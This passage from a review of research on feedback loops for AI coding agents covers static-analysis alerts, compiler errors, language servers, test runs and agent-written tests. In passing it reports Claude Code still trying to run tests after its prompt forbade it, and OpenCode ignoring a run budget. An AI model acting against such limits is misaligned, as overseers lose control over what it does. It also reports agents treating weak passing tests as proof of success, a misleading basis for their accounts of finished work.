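| Steering | 64.4 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| FDSP | 66.2 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5 | 89.5 | 72.6 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| PromSec | 44.7 | 77.6 | 59.4 | 24.1 | 23.3 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. FDSP did slightly better but used more than five times as many tokens. Every method broke some working programs, and Steering raised the share only because it secured more programs than it broke.

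Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyser, so DeepSeek could evidently find many of these flaws by rereading its own code. The alerts helped mainly by making the improvement much cheaper. Steering was no faster than FDSP, because the harness had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the model after every rollback. It took 9.6 times as long as the baseline, but the baseline took only two seconds per program, so Steering still finished in under twenty seconds.

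Comment did worse than no guidance, although the difference could be due to chance. It included the same kind of alert as Steering but no recommendation, and it never restarted a program from the beginning. Some of Steering's advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.2's advice rather than Semgrep.

No method significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark, or DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus. On BaxBench, Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that both worked and resisted attack from 38.9% to 28.6%.

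### When an alert helps

Lunghi and colleagues explain these failures with three conditions for a successful fix. The analyser must be able to detect the flaw, the alert must not contradict the task, and the model must be able to make the fix.

On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs, depending on the model, failed at least one security test, but the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. Even a model that fixed every flagged flaw would leave more than 94% of them insecure. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged about 90% of DeepSeek's working programs, but 47.6% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all the working ones, so an alert was almost no help in predicting whether a program had an exploitable flaw.

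In BaxBench, one Semgrep alert contradicts the task. A web server set to listen on `0.0.0.0` accepts connections on all of its network addresses, whereas one set to `127.0.0.1` accepts them only from the same machine. BaxBench runs each application in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine, so its specification requires `0.0.0.0`. A Semgrep rule flags this address because it can expose a server to the public. Under Steering, the models removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the baseline application had worked, even though the prompt included an instruction to put the task first.

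An application with the wrong address can start normally and still be unreachable, which also makes it hard to attack. Under Steering, successful attacks on DeepSeek's applications fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, which looks like an improvement unless you also check whether the applications worked. FDSP made the same change, and only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked afterwards.

Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human developers tend to ignore an analyser that raises too many false alarms, which leaves their code intact. Models can also reject an alert, but not reliably. When Semgrep flagged requests to user-supplied URLs, which many RiskyPy tasks require, DeepSeek kept the requests in 53.4% of cases. How the harness delivers an alert also seems to matter. With Comment, Semgrep flagged about as many of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications as without guidance, and 68.3% of the applications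 worked, compared with 65.9% at baseline.

An instruction to ignore bad alerts wasn't enough, so Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the specification before the model reads them. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix a finding or to use the specification to justify the flagged code, but they tested neither idea.

Whether a model can carry out a fix depends largely on how much code has to change. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one takes little more than a different import, while removing `eval` from a calculator requires writing new code to evaluate formulas. The next table shows the percentage of cases that Steering solved minus the percentage it broke for each rule.

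| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | +28.3 | +3.0 | −6.1 |
| `eval` | +63.6 | −33.3 | −31.6 |
| `pickle`, which can run code when loading data | +41.7 | −21.4 | −50.0 |
| Commands passed to the shell as text | −2.2 | −4.2 | −27.8 |
| Listening on `0.0.0.0` | −23.1 | −15.9 | −25.9 |

The Qwen models often removed the flagged pattern and then failed to build a working program around its replacement. The larger Qwen model did little better, so size alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, and the experiment can't separate these factors. Some samples are also small, with only six cases behind the −50.0 for `pickle`.

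These scores probably make Steering look better than it is. If the original program was already secure, the case counts as "did nothing", even if the revision broke the program. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek ended up with about 31 fewer working programs over three runs, but the scores include only about 14 breakages.

All three models worked without tools of their own. A coding agent in a ReAct loop could start the server, find that it doesn't respond and restore the address. Lunghi and colleagues expect that agents may react differently to alerts, but they didn't test any agents.

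### Repairing finished code

Most earlier experiments gave the model an analyser's report on a complete program and let it revise the code several times. Their results look much better, partly because the analyser that guided the model also scored it. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments on RiskyPy, guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but their independent oracle confirmed a gain in only two.

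Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, used this kind of repair to improve general code quality as well as security. GPT-4o wrote Python programs for 470 tasks, and Bandit and the linter Pylint checked them. The harness inserted a description of each selected alert next to the code it referred to and asked for a corrected version. It favoured security alerts over stylistic ones, and it kept a revision only if its overall score was at least as good as before. Any program that failed its tests ranked below any program that passed. This continued for up to ten rounds. With five alerts per round, the results were:

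| Programs with at least one alert for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| Style and documentation | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| Warnings about reliability | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure that is hard to maintain | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| Errors | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The model was best at mechanical jobs such as adding missing documentation and deleting unused imports, and had more trouble fixing errors. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. Giving the model one alert at a time worked worse than giving it several. About 5% of revisions introduced new security problems.

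The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 37.2% to 47.5%. This increase can't be attributed to static analysis alone, because the harness also returned the errors from failed tests and rejected revisions that broke a passing program.

One of the paper's examples shows why the tests were needed. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit warned that the function inserted the table's name directly into the query, where an attacker might manipulate it. The model's revision replaced the name with a placeholder, which is the standard fix for values in a query. Blyth and colleagues describe the alert as resolved, but SQLite, the database in the example, doesn't accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new query would fail every time.

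An analyser's report can still help a model that wouldn't have found the problem unaided. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) measured detection and repair separately in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*. Four models wrote C programs for 89 tasks, and Meta's static analyser Infer raised 44 alerts about problems such as memory leaks and invalid pointers. Manual inspection confirmed that 39 of these were real.

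The researchers then asked each model whether the programs contained particular types of flaw. The programs contained 25 flaws, counting repeated flaws of the same type in one program once. Llama 3 70B found five and Llama 3 8B found one. Gemma 7B found 23, but only by answering yes to most questions, and at most 4% of its yes answers were correct.

The same models did much better when they received Infer's alerts, with the type and line of each problem. In up to six rounds, they removed about 77% of the alerts, and the two best models removed 89%. Failed tests were harder to act on. The best model repaired 59% of the programs that had failed, and the worst repaired 13%. An alert usually points to the line that needs to change, but a failed test shows only that the result is wrong, so the model has to work out why.

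Infer was also the test of whether the security repairs had succeeded, so the 77% doesn't show how many of the repaired programs still worked. Dolcetti and colleagues observed that false alarms seemed to do little harm, which conflicts with the BaxBench result. The difference may come from the kinds of alerts, since an unnecessary buffer-size check rarely breaks a program, but changing a server's address can make it useless.

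The weak detection results are probably out of date, since all four models were released by early 2024. In Gattermayer and Převrátil (2026), *Wake 5*, three GPT-5.6 models reviewed a large Go program with and without static-analysis tools. Without the tools, they found 58% to 71% of 55 known bugs and correctly dismissed at least 80% of the cases that weren't bugs. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model at this level has less to gain from an analyser that only points out where to look.

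### Type checkers and compilers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the effect of type-checker feedback alone. The most direct evidence is still the Pyrefly team's comparison, which found a small gain, and only in well-typed code.

*Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses the type checker Mypy to help a model add type declarations to a program. Mypy reports errors, and the model corrects its declarations until Mypy passes or the loop reaches its limit. The added declarations could make later checks more useful.

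*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) enforces the type rules of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, as the model writes. The system blocks text that would break a rule, so the model has no alert to read. Compilation errors fell by 75.3% on one set of problems and 52.1% on another. The share of programs that worked on the first attempt rose by only 3.5% when the model wrote new code, but by 37.0% when it repaired code that had failed to compile. Most of the errors the system prevented were evidently not what kept new programs from working.

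Compiler errors are the closest well-measured substitute for type-checker errors, although they also cover syntax errors and missing functions. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models on 699 programming tasks in C. If the code didn't compile, the harness returned the error to the model, which had up to five attempts in total. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In the tasks that improved most, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined functions by 87%. The compiler's messages for both kinds of error identify fairly precisely what needs fixing.

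Kjellberg and colleagues found little sign that the compiler made the programs better at their tasks. For most models, the programs' similarity to reference solutions barely changed. The researchers also checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the difference was in programs that now compiled and solved part of the task.

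The largest gain was for Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, which went from 18.0% to 97.4%. Some of this gain may come from being allowed to try again rather than from the compiler's messages, because the baseline allowed only one attempt and the model's second attempts had almost no text in common with its first.

### Static analysis as a map

An agent can also use static analysis to navigate a project, by querying a language server for definitions and references rather than alerts.

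*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) gave two existing models language-server tools and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax-M2.1's resolve rate rose from 68.4% to 70.4%, and its turns per task fell from 82 to 77. GLM-4.7's resolve rate rose from 66.2% to 67.6%, and its turns per task fell from 97.3 to 94.4. The resolve-rate gains are ten and seven tasks out of 500 and could be due to chance, but it is mildly encouraging that both models improved on both measures.

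Song and colleagues then trained their own model, SWE-Master, on successful trajectories that used the tools. The trained model used 23.7% fewer input tokens and 17.5% fewer turns, while its resolve rate barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%. They warn that these reductions don't come from the tools alone, because the extra training also changed the model's behavior. A fair test would need a second model with the same amount of extra training but no language server.

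One of their examples shows how the tools can help. A function in the Python library xarray was supposed to return a modified copy of a dataset but also changed the original. An agent that relied on text search read the code in fragments, ran tests repeatedly and failed after 91 steps. An agent with the language server followed the definitions from one function to the next and found one that returned the original object instead of a copy. It solved the task in 57 steps. The two agents ran in different harnesses, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

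Xu's smaller experiment had less favourable results. When the task was to find the file that needed changing, replacing text search with a language server increased token use by 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 118% for Sonnet 4.6. Token use fell only for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, which used 26% fewer tokens. In these tasks the issue usually named the relevant code, so a text search could find it immediately.

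Xu also found that the distinctiveness of a name is a good predictor of when a language server is worth using. In the web framework Hono, only 7% of the calls to `parseAccept` that the model listed after a text search were real. The language server raised the accuracy score for that function by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. For `decodeBase64`, text search gave no false results and the language server added nothing. An agent could therefore start with a text search and switch to the language server if the results look ambiguous.

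The GPT-5.6 review by Gattermayer and Převrátil tested whether static analysis tools help models find bugs. Both work on Wake, a framework for testing blockchain programs, but this experiment used a separate MCP server for Go. Its eleven tools report diagnostics, definitions, references and callers, among other things. Each model processed 168 cases, once with the tools and once without. The comparison covers the 134 cases in which every model gave a usable answer both times, of which 55 were known bugs and 79 were not bugs.

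| Model | Bugs found with tools | Bugs found without | Non-bugs dismissed with tools | Non-bugs dismissed without | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 38 | 39 | 70 | 69 | +8.1% |
| Terra | 32 | 34 | 70 | 66 | 0.0% |
| Luna | 32 | 32 | 67 | 63 | +12.7% |

None of the models found more bugs with the tools. All three raised fewer false alarms, and the share of their reported bugs that were real rose by 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points. None of the differences in bugs found or non-bugs dismissed was statistically significant, but with only 55 bugs, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Terra's result is especially uninformative because Terra used the tools in only 32% of its runs, compared with 96% for Luna.

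Gattermayer and Převrátil conclude that facts about the structure of code helped the models verify a suspected bug but not discover one. This is plausible because the tools couldn't provide the information that matters most in a security review, such as whether an attacker's input can reach a particular function. Gattermayer and Převrátil propose that the next experiments test tools that trace how input moves through the code.

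## What does running tests add, and what does it cost?

Coding agents run tests often, averaging 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 public SWE-bench trajectories (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *To Run or Not to Run*). Two experiments have measured how much running tests helps, and their results seem to conflict. At Meta, an agent could repair about 50% more failures when it was given test results. On SWE-bench, two commercial agents did almost as well when the prompt forbade them to run tests.

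### A repair agent at Meta

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that starts from a test that has just failed. A rule-based bot detects the failure, looks for the code change that caused it, and passes the error trace to the agent. The agent, built on Meta's Llama models, works in a ReAct loop with 15 actions. Twelve of these look something up, such as a file, a method or the details of an earlier change. The other three are editing a file, running the tests and ending the task.

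The researchers tried the agent on 123 real failures from two large code repositories, in 15 programming languages. An engineer had already fixed each failure by changing the source code rather than the test. A repair succeeded if the tests that had failed now passed. The four conditions differed in the feedback that the agent received on its edits:

| Feedback | Tasks solved | Share | Steps per task | Solved at least once in five runs |
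|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 28.5% | 6.8 | 46.3% |
| Static analysis | 42 | 34.1% | 8.4 | 49.0% |
| Test execution | 54 | 43.9% | 12.2 | 61.0% |
| Both | 52 | 42.3% | 11.8 | 58.5% |

Test results alone helped the agent solve 19 more tasks, and static analysis alone helped it solve 7 more. With both, the agent solved two fewer tasks than with tests alone, a difference that another run could easily reverse. This agrees with the LLMLOOP experiment, where static analysis added almost nothing after the supplied tests had run. Maddila and colleagues still put the combination into production, partly because fewer runs hit an error (0.2% instead of 1.0%). With 123 tasks, 1.0% is about one run, so this is a weak reason to prefer the combination.

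The agent received the original error trace in all four conditions, so the gain of 19 tasks came from seeing the effect of each edit, not from learning how the test had originally failed.

Test feedback nearly doubled the number of steps. Each step also used more tokens, because error traces are long and stay in the context. An alternative is to run the agent several times without feedback. At least one of five runs without feedback succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, slightly more than the 43.9% from a single run with test results. But five runs take about 34 steps in total, and somebody still has to run the test to find out which ones worked.

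From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 repairs at Meta. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of those published. Every published repair had passed the original test, a language model acting as judge, and Meta's wider automated checks. In a trial on 244 of the agent's patches, the judge rejected only 72 of the 187 that engineers considered unacceptable.

The merge rate probably understates how many repairs were correct. In a sample of 100 review comments, 47 were mainly about tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed at random. Eleven pointed out effects on live systems that the agent couldn't have known about, such as the removal of a setting that was still in use. Six were about whether the code or the test should change, which a test run can't determine.

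### Taking the test runs away

Lin and colleagues started with agents that normally run tests and restricted them. They used 200 SWE-bench tasks, the first 100 each from Lite and Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model. Each agent attempted every task at five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 runs:

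1. No runs. The prompt forbids running tests or project scripts, and the environment lacks the packages that the project needs.
2. A budget of one point. A test run costs one point and a script costs 0.3.
3. A budget of three points, with the same prices.
4. A reminder. The agent may run anything, but the prompt asks it to keep the cost in mind.
5. No limit.

Even at the first level, the agents could read all the code and run short Python snippets that didn't depend on the project. The table shows how many tasks out of 100 each agent solved.

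| Agent | Tasks | No runs | One point | Three points | Reminder | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, unlimited runs raised the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points over no runs. None of the six differences between these two levels was statistically significant.

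The savings from skipping test runs depended heavily on the agent. Without them, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and 48% to 54% less time, finishing a task in nine or ten minutes instead of 17 to 21. Codex used only 1% to 14% fewer tokens and saved little or no time, because test output was a small part of its much larger total. An agent that never runs tests also doesn't need a working environment for every project. These figures leave out the work of maintaining such environments, and avoiding that work could be the largest saving for a company with many projects.

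When only the prompt banned running tests, Claude Code still tried to run them about 0.8 times per task, and about half of these attempts gave it a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the harness blocking the commands. Claude Code solved 63 of 100, compared with 67 without limits.

Test runs may still be useful despite these results. A gap of four tasks in 100 could be chance or a modest real benefit, and only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. The commercial agents solved 21 tasks only with unlimited test runs and 16 only with none. Some of these differences would have appeared even if the researchers had run the same condition twice.

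The small model did best with a budget of one point. With that budget, OpenCode solved 14 Lite tasks and 17 Verified tasks, compared with 6 and 14 without limits. Lin and colleagues suggest that long test output was filling the model's 65,000-token context window. Without limits, OpenCode produced a patch for about half of the tasks, compared with about three quarters under the one-point budget.

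Their counts cast doubt on this explanation, because OpenCode didn't keep to the budget. With a budget of one point, it tried to run tests an average of 12.9 times per Lite task, compared with 10.7 without limits. On Verified, the averages were 11.0 with one point and 11.5 without limits. The prompt seems to have helped without reducing the number of test runs, so the result is not good evidence that a small model should get only one.

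### Why the runs changed so little

Claude Code and Codex rarely needed a test run to find the faulty code. Among the tasks they solved both with and without runs, they edited at least one of the right files over 95% of the time in either condition. Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 64 of 116 such tasks, usually to reproduce the bug. About half of these runs returned output that could not help locate the bug, such as a missing-package error or a message that all tests had passed.

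The commercial agents also revised their patches less than one would expect in a repair loop. Whether or not they could run tests, they made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts, and if that edit was correct, a test could only confirm it.

When the patch was wrong, the tests that the agents chose often failed to reveal the problem. Lin and colleagues looked at failed tasks on which the agent had run tests after editing. At least one of these runs had passed on 65 of 80 tasks for Claude Code (81%) and on all 52 for Codex. One passing run is weak evidence of a correct patch, since it may have used an unrelated test or come before an edit that broke something. Still, the results show that a passing test was not a reliable sign that these agents had completed the task.

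OpenCode had a different problem. It ran tests after editing on 90 of the tasks it failed, and got a passing run on only 10 of them. The tests usually showed that something was wrong, but OpenCode couldn't fix it.

Lin and colleagues found no sign that tests matter more for complicated repairs. On 13 Verified tasks where the human repair changed at least four separate places in the code, Claude Code solved six without test runs and three with unlimited runs. Thirteen tasks are too few to conclude that tests do harm, although long test output might distract a model from a change that it has to plan as a whole.

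### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely reason is that the agents were running different tests. At Meta, the `run_tests` action ran the same tests that decided success, so an agent that got them to pass had solved the task by definition. A SWE-bench agent can't run the tests that decide success, so it has to rely on the project's existing tests, which usually miss the reported bug, and on tests it writes itself, which may contain the same misunderstanding as its patch.

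A feedback loop can't repair a fault that no visible test reveals. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one setting, all 55 programs from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests, so the loop made no revisions, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

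Even a large set of tests can miss many faults. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models build 56 web services from written specifications. With 7,250 tests in the benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed every test for 31 of the services. The researchers then added 640 tests for behaviour that the specifications required but the original tests did not check, and the number of services that passed every test fell to 16. An agent that could run only the original tests would have had no reason to keep working on the other 15.

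Cuadron and Gupta (2026) test the explanation more directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests to change the same project. The agents could run code and tests as they liked but received no results from the hidden tests that decided success. On average, the project passed all the hidden tests at the end of 51% of the sequences.

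In another condition, when the hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received a message stating only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed sequences to 59%. In a related experiment, restarting the agent on the same faulty code without the message didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from the message rather than the restart.

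Naming the failing tests helped much more. The table shows the share of failures that two models repaired from the same starting points.

| Feedback | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", one attempt | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| "Verification failed", up to four attempts | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Names of the failing tests, one attempt | 44.5% | 37.1% |

These agents could already run any test they could find or write, but they still made many more repairs when given a few test names. However, with the names, 12.0% of Opus 5.5's repair attempts broke a test that had previously passed, compared with 7.2% when it was told only that verification had failed.

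Access to the hidden tests that decide whether a task is solved doesn't guarantee a repair either. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) compared several agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent mini-SWE-agent works through a plain shell and can't see the hidden tests. With the model Qwen3.5, it solved an average of 118 tasks from the issue alone, and 150 when the researchers added the failing hidden tests and their output to the issue. RepairAgent could run the hidden tests itself, within a limit of 40 commands, but solved only 50 tasks with the same model, though it solved 133 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two agents differ in many other ways, so RepairAgent's lower score can't be attributed to test access, but that access wasn't enough to make up for the agent's weaknesses.

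RepairAgent often lacked an explanation of the failure. Smytzek and colleagues built a tool that runs both passing and failing tests, records their conditions, values and function calls, and lists where the failing runs differ. For example, the list might show that a failing run reached a line with y smaller than x, while a passing run reached it with x and y equal. With this list, RepairAgent solved 170 tasks using Qwen3.5 and 268 using Haiku 4.5. Mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 solved an average of 198 tasks with the list and 234 with both the list and the test output.

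Producing each list took a median of 40 minutes of machine time and didn't require a language model, and the tokens used per solved task fell by half or more. The method needs a test that reproduces the bug, which Meta's agent always has and a SWE-bench agent has to create. In Smytzek and colleagues' experiment, the lists came from the benchmark's hidden tests, so gains this large are unlikely for an agent that has only a bug report.

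The strength of the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Meta's agent used Llama models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 solved most of their tasks without running a test. A model that writes a correct patch on the first attempt gains little from feedback. But weaker models don't always gain more. OpenCode, the weakest agent in Lin and colleagues' experiment, solved 20 tasks with unlimited test runs and 20 with none.

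The gains in Cuadron and Gupta's results don't follow model strength either. The failure message raised the share of completed sequences by 7.1 points for Opus 5.5, their strongest model, and by 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8, their weakest. Among models of intermediate strength, it added 22.1 points for GLM-5.3 and only 1.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to the deciding tests therefore explains the disagreement better than model strength does, although no experiment has varied both on Meta's tasks.

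Memorization is harder to rule out. A model whose training data included a SWE-bench repair can reproduce it without running a test. This is less likely with Meta's benchmark, which used failures from the previous 90 days in private code. Lin and colleagues compared each agent's patches with and without test runs. Only 24% of Claude Code's pairs and 1% of Codex's were identical, so word-for-word recall is unlikely to explain most of the results. A model could still have memorized the idea of a repair and write it differently each time.

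Lin and colleagues also argue that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified was published. This is weak evidence, because the repairs were already public in 2023.

No study seems to have repeated the ban on test runs with the models of late 2026. Newer agents' own tests are still only a weak sign of success. In *FeatureArc* (2026), whose agents include Claude Code with Opus 5.5, agents passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of the development stages that ended with a passing self-test and in 45.2% of those that ended with a failing one.

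### Choosing a few relevant tests

An agent that does run tests has to decide which ones. The projects in SWE-bench have thousands, and running them all takes an average of almost 24 minutes. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, present TestPrune, which picks a handful of existing tests that are likely to matter for an issue. It works in three steps:

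1. A language model reads the issue and names the files, and then the functions, that might contain the bug.
2. The model picks ten test files that might exercise these functions. TestPrune runs the tests in them that currently pass and records which lines of the suspicious functions each test reaches.
3. TestPrune selects the test that reaches the most lines, crosses those lines off, and repeats the search with the lines that remain. It stops when no test reaches a new line.

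Each round of the third step picks the test that reaches the most lines that no selected test has reached yet. When two or three tests tie, TestPrune keeps them all, because they may check different things about the same lines. When more than three tie, the language model chooses among them. This procedure doesn't always find the smallest possible set, but an exact search could take far too long.

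TestPrune selected an average of nine tests, which ran in 52 seconds. About 63% of them exercised a function that contained the bug. On average, the selected tests covered 71% of the lines that the full suite covered in those functions. Selecting the tests cost at most about $0.05 per task.

Chen and colleagues gave two agents a tool that runs the selected tests:

| | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Trae Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
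|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
| Solved without TestPrune | 170 of 300 | 325 of 500 |
| Solved with TestPrune | 186 of 300 | 351 of 500 |
| Cost per task | $1.18 → $0.91 | $0.62 → $0.57 |
| Steps per task | 64.6 → 58.3 | 39.7 → 37.7 |

Both agents solved more tasks at a lower cost, and both increases were statistically significant. The choice of tests may not account for all of the gain, because the new prompt also told the agents to run the tool before they started and again after writing a patch. The original agents had no such instruction. A fairer comparison would give agents the same instruction with a random set of tests or with the whole suite.

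These gains fit the explanation about deciding tests, though they seem surprising after Lin and colleagues' results. TestPrune's selection probably overlaps with the existing tests that a SWE-bench patch must not break, or at least covers similar behaviour, so it gives the agent part of the oracle. Running the selected tests can show the agent that a patch has broken something, even if it can't confirm that the patch has fixed the bug.

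One Django task shows how TestPrune can save work. The bug affected database queries that followed a relation through several tables. The agent's first patch fixed these queries but broke simpler ones that involved a single relation. With TestPrune, the agent ran the selected tests, found the damage at step 51 and had a correct patch by step 57. Without TestPrune, it noticed the damage at step 64, spent more than 50 steps switching between the two faults, and submitted a wrong patch. The task took 84 steps and $1.94 with TestPrune, compared with 120 steps and $3.74 without.

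The selected tests could also help an agent find the bug. In another Django task, SWE-agent changed the wrong function without TestPrune. With TestPrune, it ran a related test early, used the test's name to find the right function, and wrote a script that reproduced the bug, calling the function the way the test did.

Both models date from 2025. TestPrune may add less to a newer model that is better at finding relevant tests by itself, but no experiment seems to have checked this.

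TestPrune also made some results worse. SWE-agent failed on 8 tasks that it had solved without the tool, and Trae Agent failed on 17. Chen and colleagues traced most of these failures to test selections that covered the general area of the bug but not the faulty behaviour. The selected tests all passed, so the agent concluded that its patch worked and stopped exploring. Without those tests, it would have continued and might have found the correct repair.

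## Can an agent rely on tests that agents write?

Bug reports rarely include a test that reproduces the bug, so coding agents often write one. How often they do this depends mostly on the model. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026; not the team that built TestPrune) analyses 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of these runs, six models each attempted all 500 tasks with the agent's ordinary prompt, which recommends testing edge cases but otherwise leaves testing to the model.

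| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it resolved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote one for nearly every task. GPT-5.2 may still have tested its work, because Chen and colleagues counted only complete Python files with test-like names, not short checks typed into the shell or runs of the project's existing tests. The models also differ in too many other ways for this table to show how much writing tests helps.

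Comparing tasks within one model doesn't settle the question either. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84.9% of the tasks it resolved and 79.7% of those it didn't. Across all six models, agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times) than on tasks they resolved (4.82), probably because agents work longer on hard tasks.

Many of these files contain few assertions. An assertion such as `assert result == 3` fails if the result is wrong, while `print(result)` only displays it. Leaving out GPT-5.2, which wrote too few files to analyse, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of five to one. Printed values can show a model how unfamiliar code behaves, but the model has to judge whether they are right, and it may judge wrongly if it has misunderstood the task.

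### Asking for tests, and forbidding them

In the other 2,000 runs, four of the models repeated the 500 tasks with changed prompts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were told to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner were told to write none.

| Model | New test files | Tasks resolved | Change in resolve rate, with 95% interval (points) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
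|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Required | 359 → 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Required | 371 → 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to +1.4) | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Forbidden | 317 → 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to +1.2) | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Forbidden | 300 → 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to +2.2) | −32.9% | −14.0% |

Kimi used about half as many tokens without test files and resolved 13 fewer tasks. None of the four changes in the resolve rate was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tests are useless. Kimi's interval runs from 32 fewer resolved tasks to six more, and a loss of 32 would be a tenth of the tasks it had solved. Chen and colleagues note that their results don't establish that the two prompts work equally well.

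The experiment also did not ban testing completely. Kimi still wrote a test file on about 30% of tasks, and both models could run existing tests or check their work in the shell. Some of the original runs used a different version of the harness or a different route to the model, and each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

DeepSeek's results suggest that its tests were useful. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. On the remaining tasks, the gains outnumbered the losses. This evidence is weak because the model's own behaviour determined which tasks fell into each group.

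With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, which left its total unchanged. Some tasks would switch between solved and failed in any repeat of the experiment, so the 27 gains can't be credited to the tests.

### One misunderstanding, two mistakes

In the worked trace with `stats.py`, a test that somebody else had written showed the agent that `average` crashes on an empty list. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain what can go wrong when the agent writes the test. Suppose a bug occurs only when a function receives an empty list, and the agent overlooks this condition. It repairs the function for ordinary lists, then writes a test that uses an ordinary list. The test passes, so the agent concludes that the bug is gone.

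The patch and the test agree because they come from the same misreading of the issue. Asking the agent for ten more tests may not help, since it can overlook the empty list in all of them. A test from somebody who understands the issue differently is more likely to expose the mistake.

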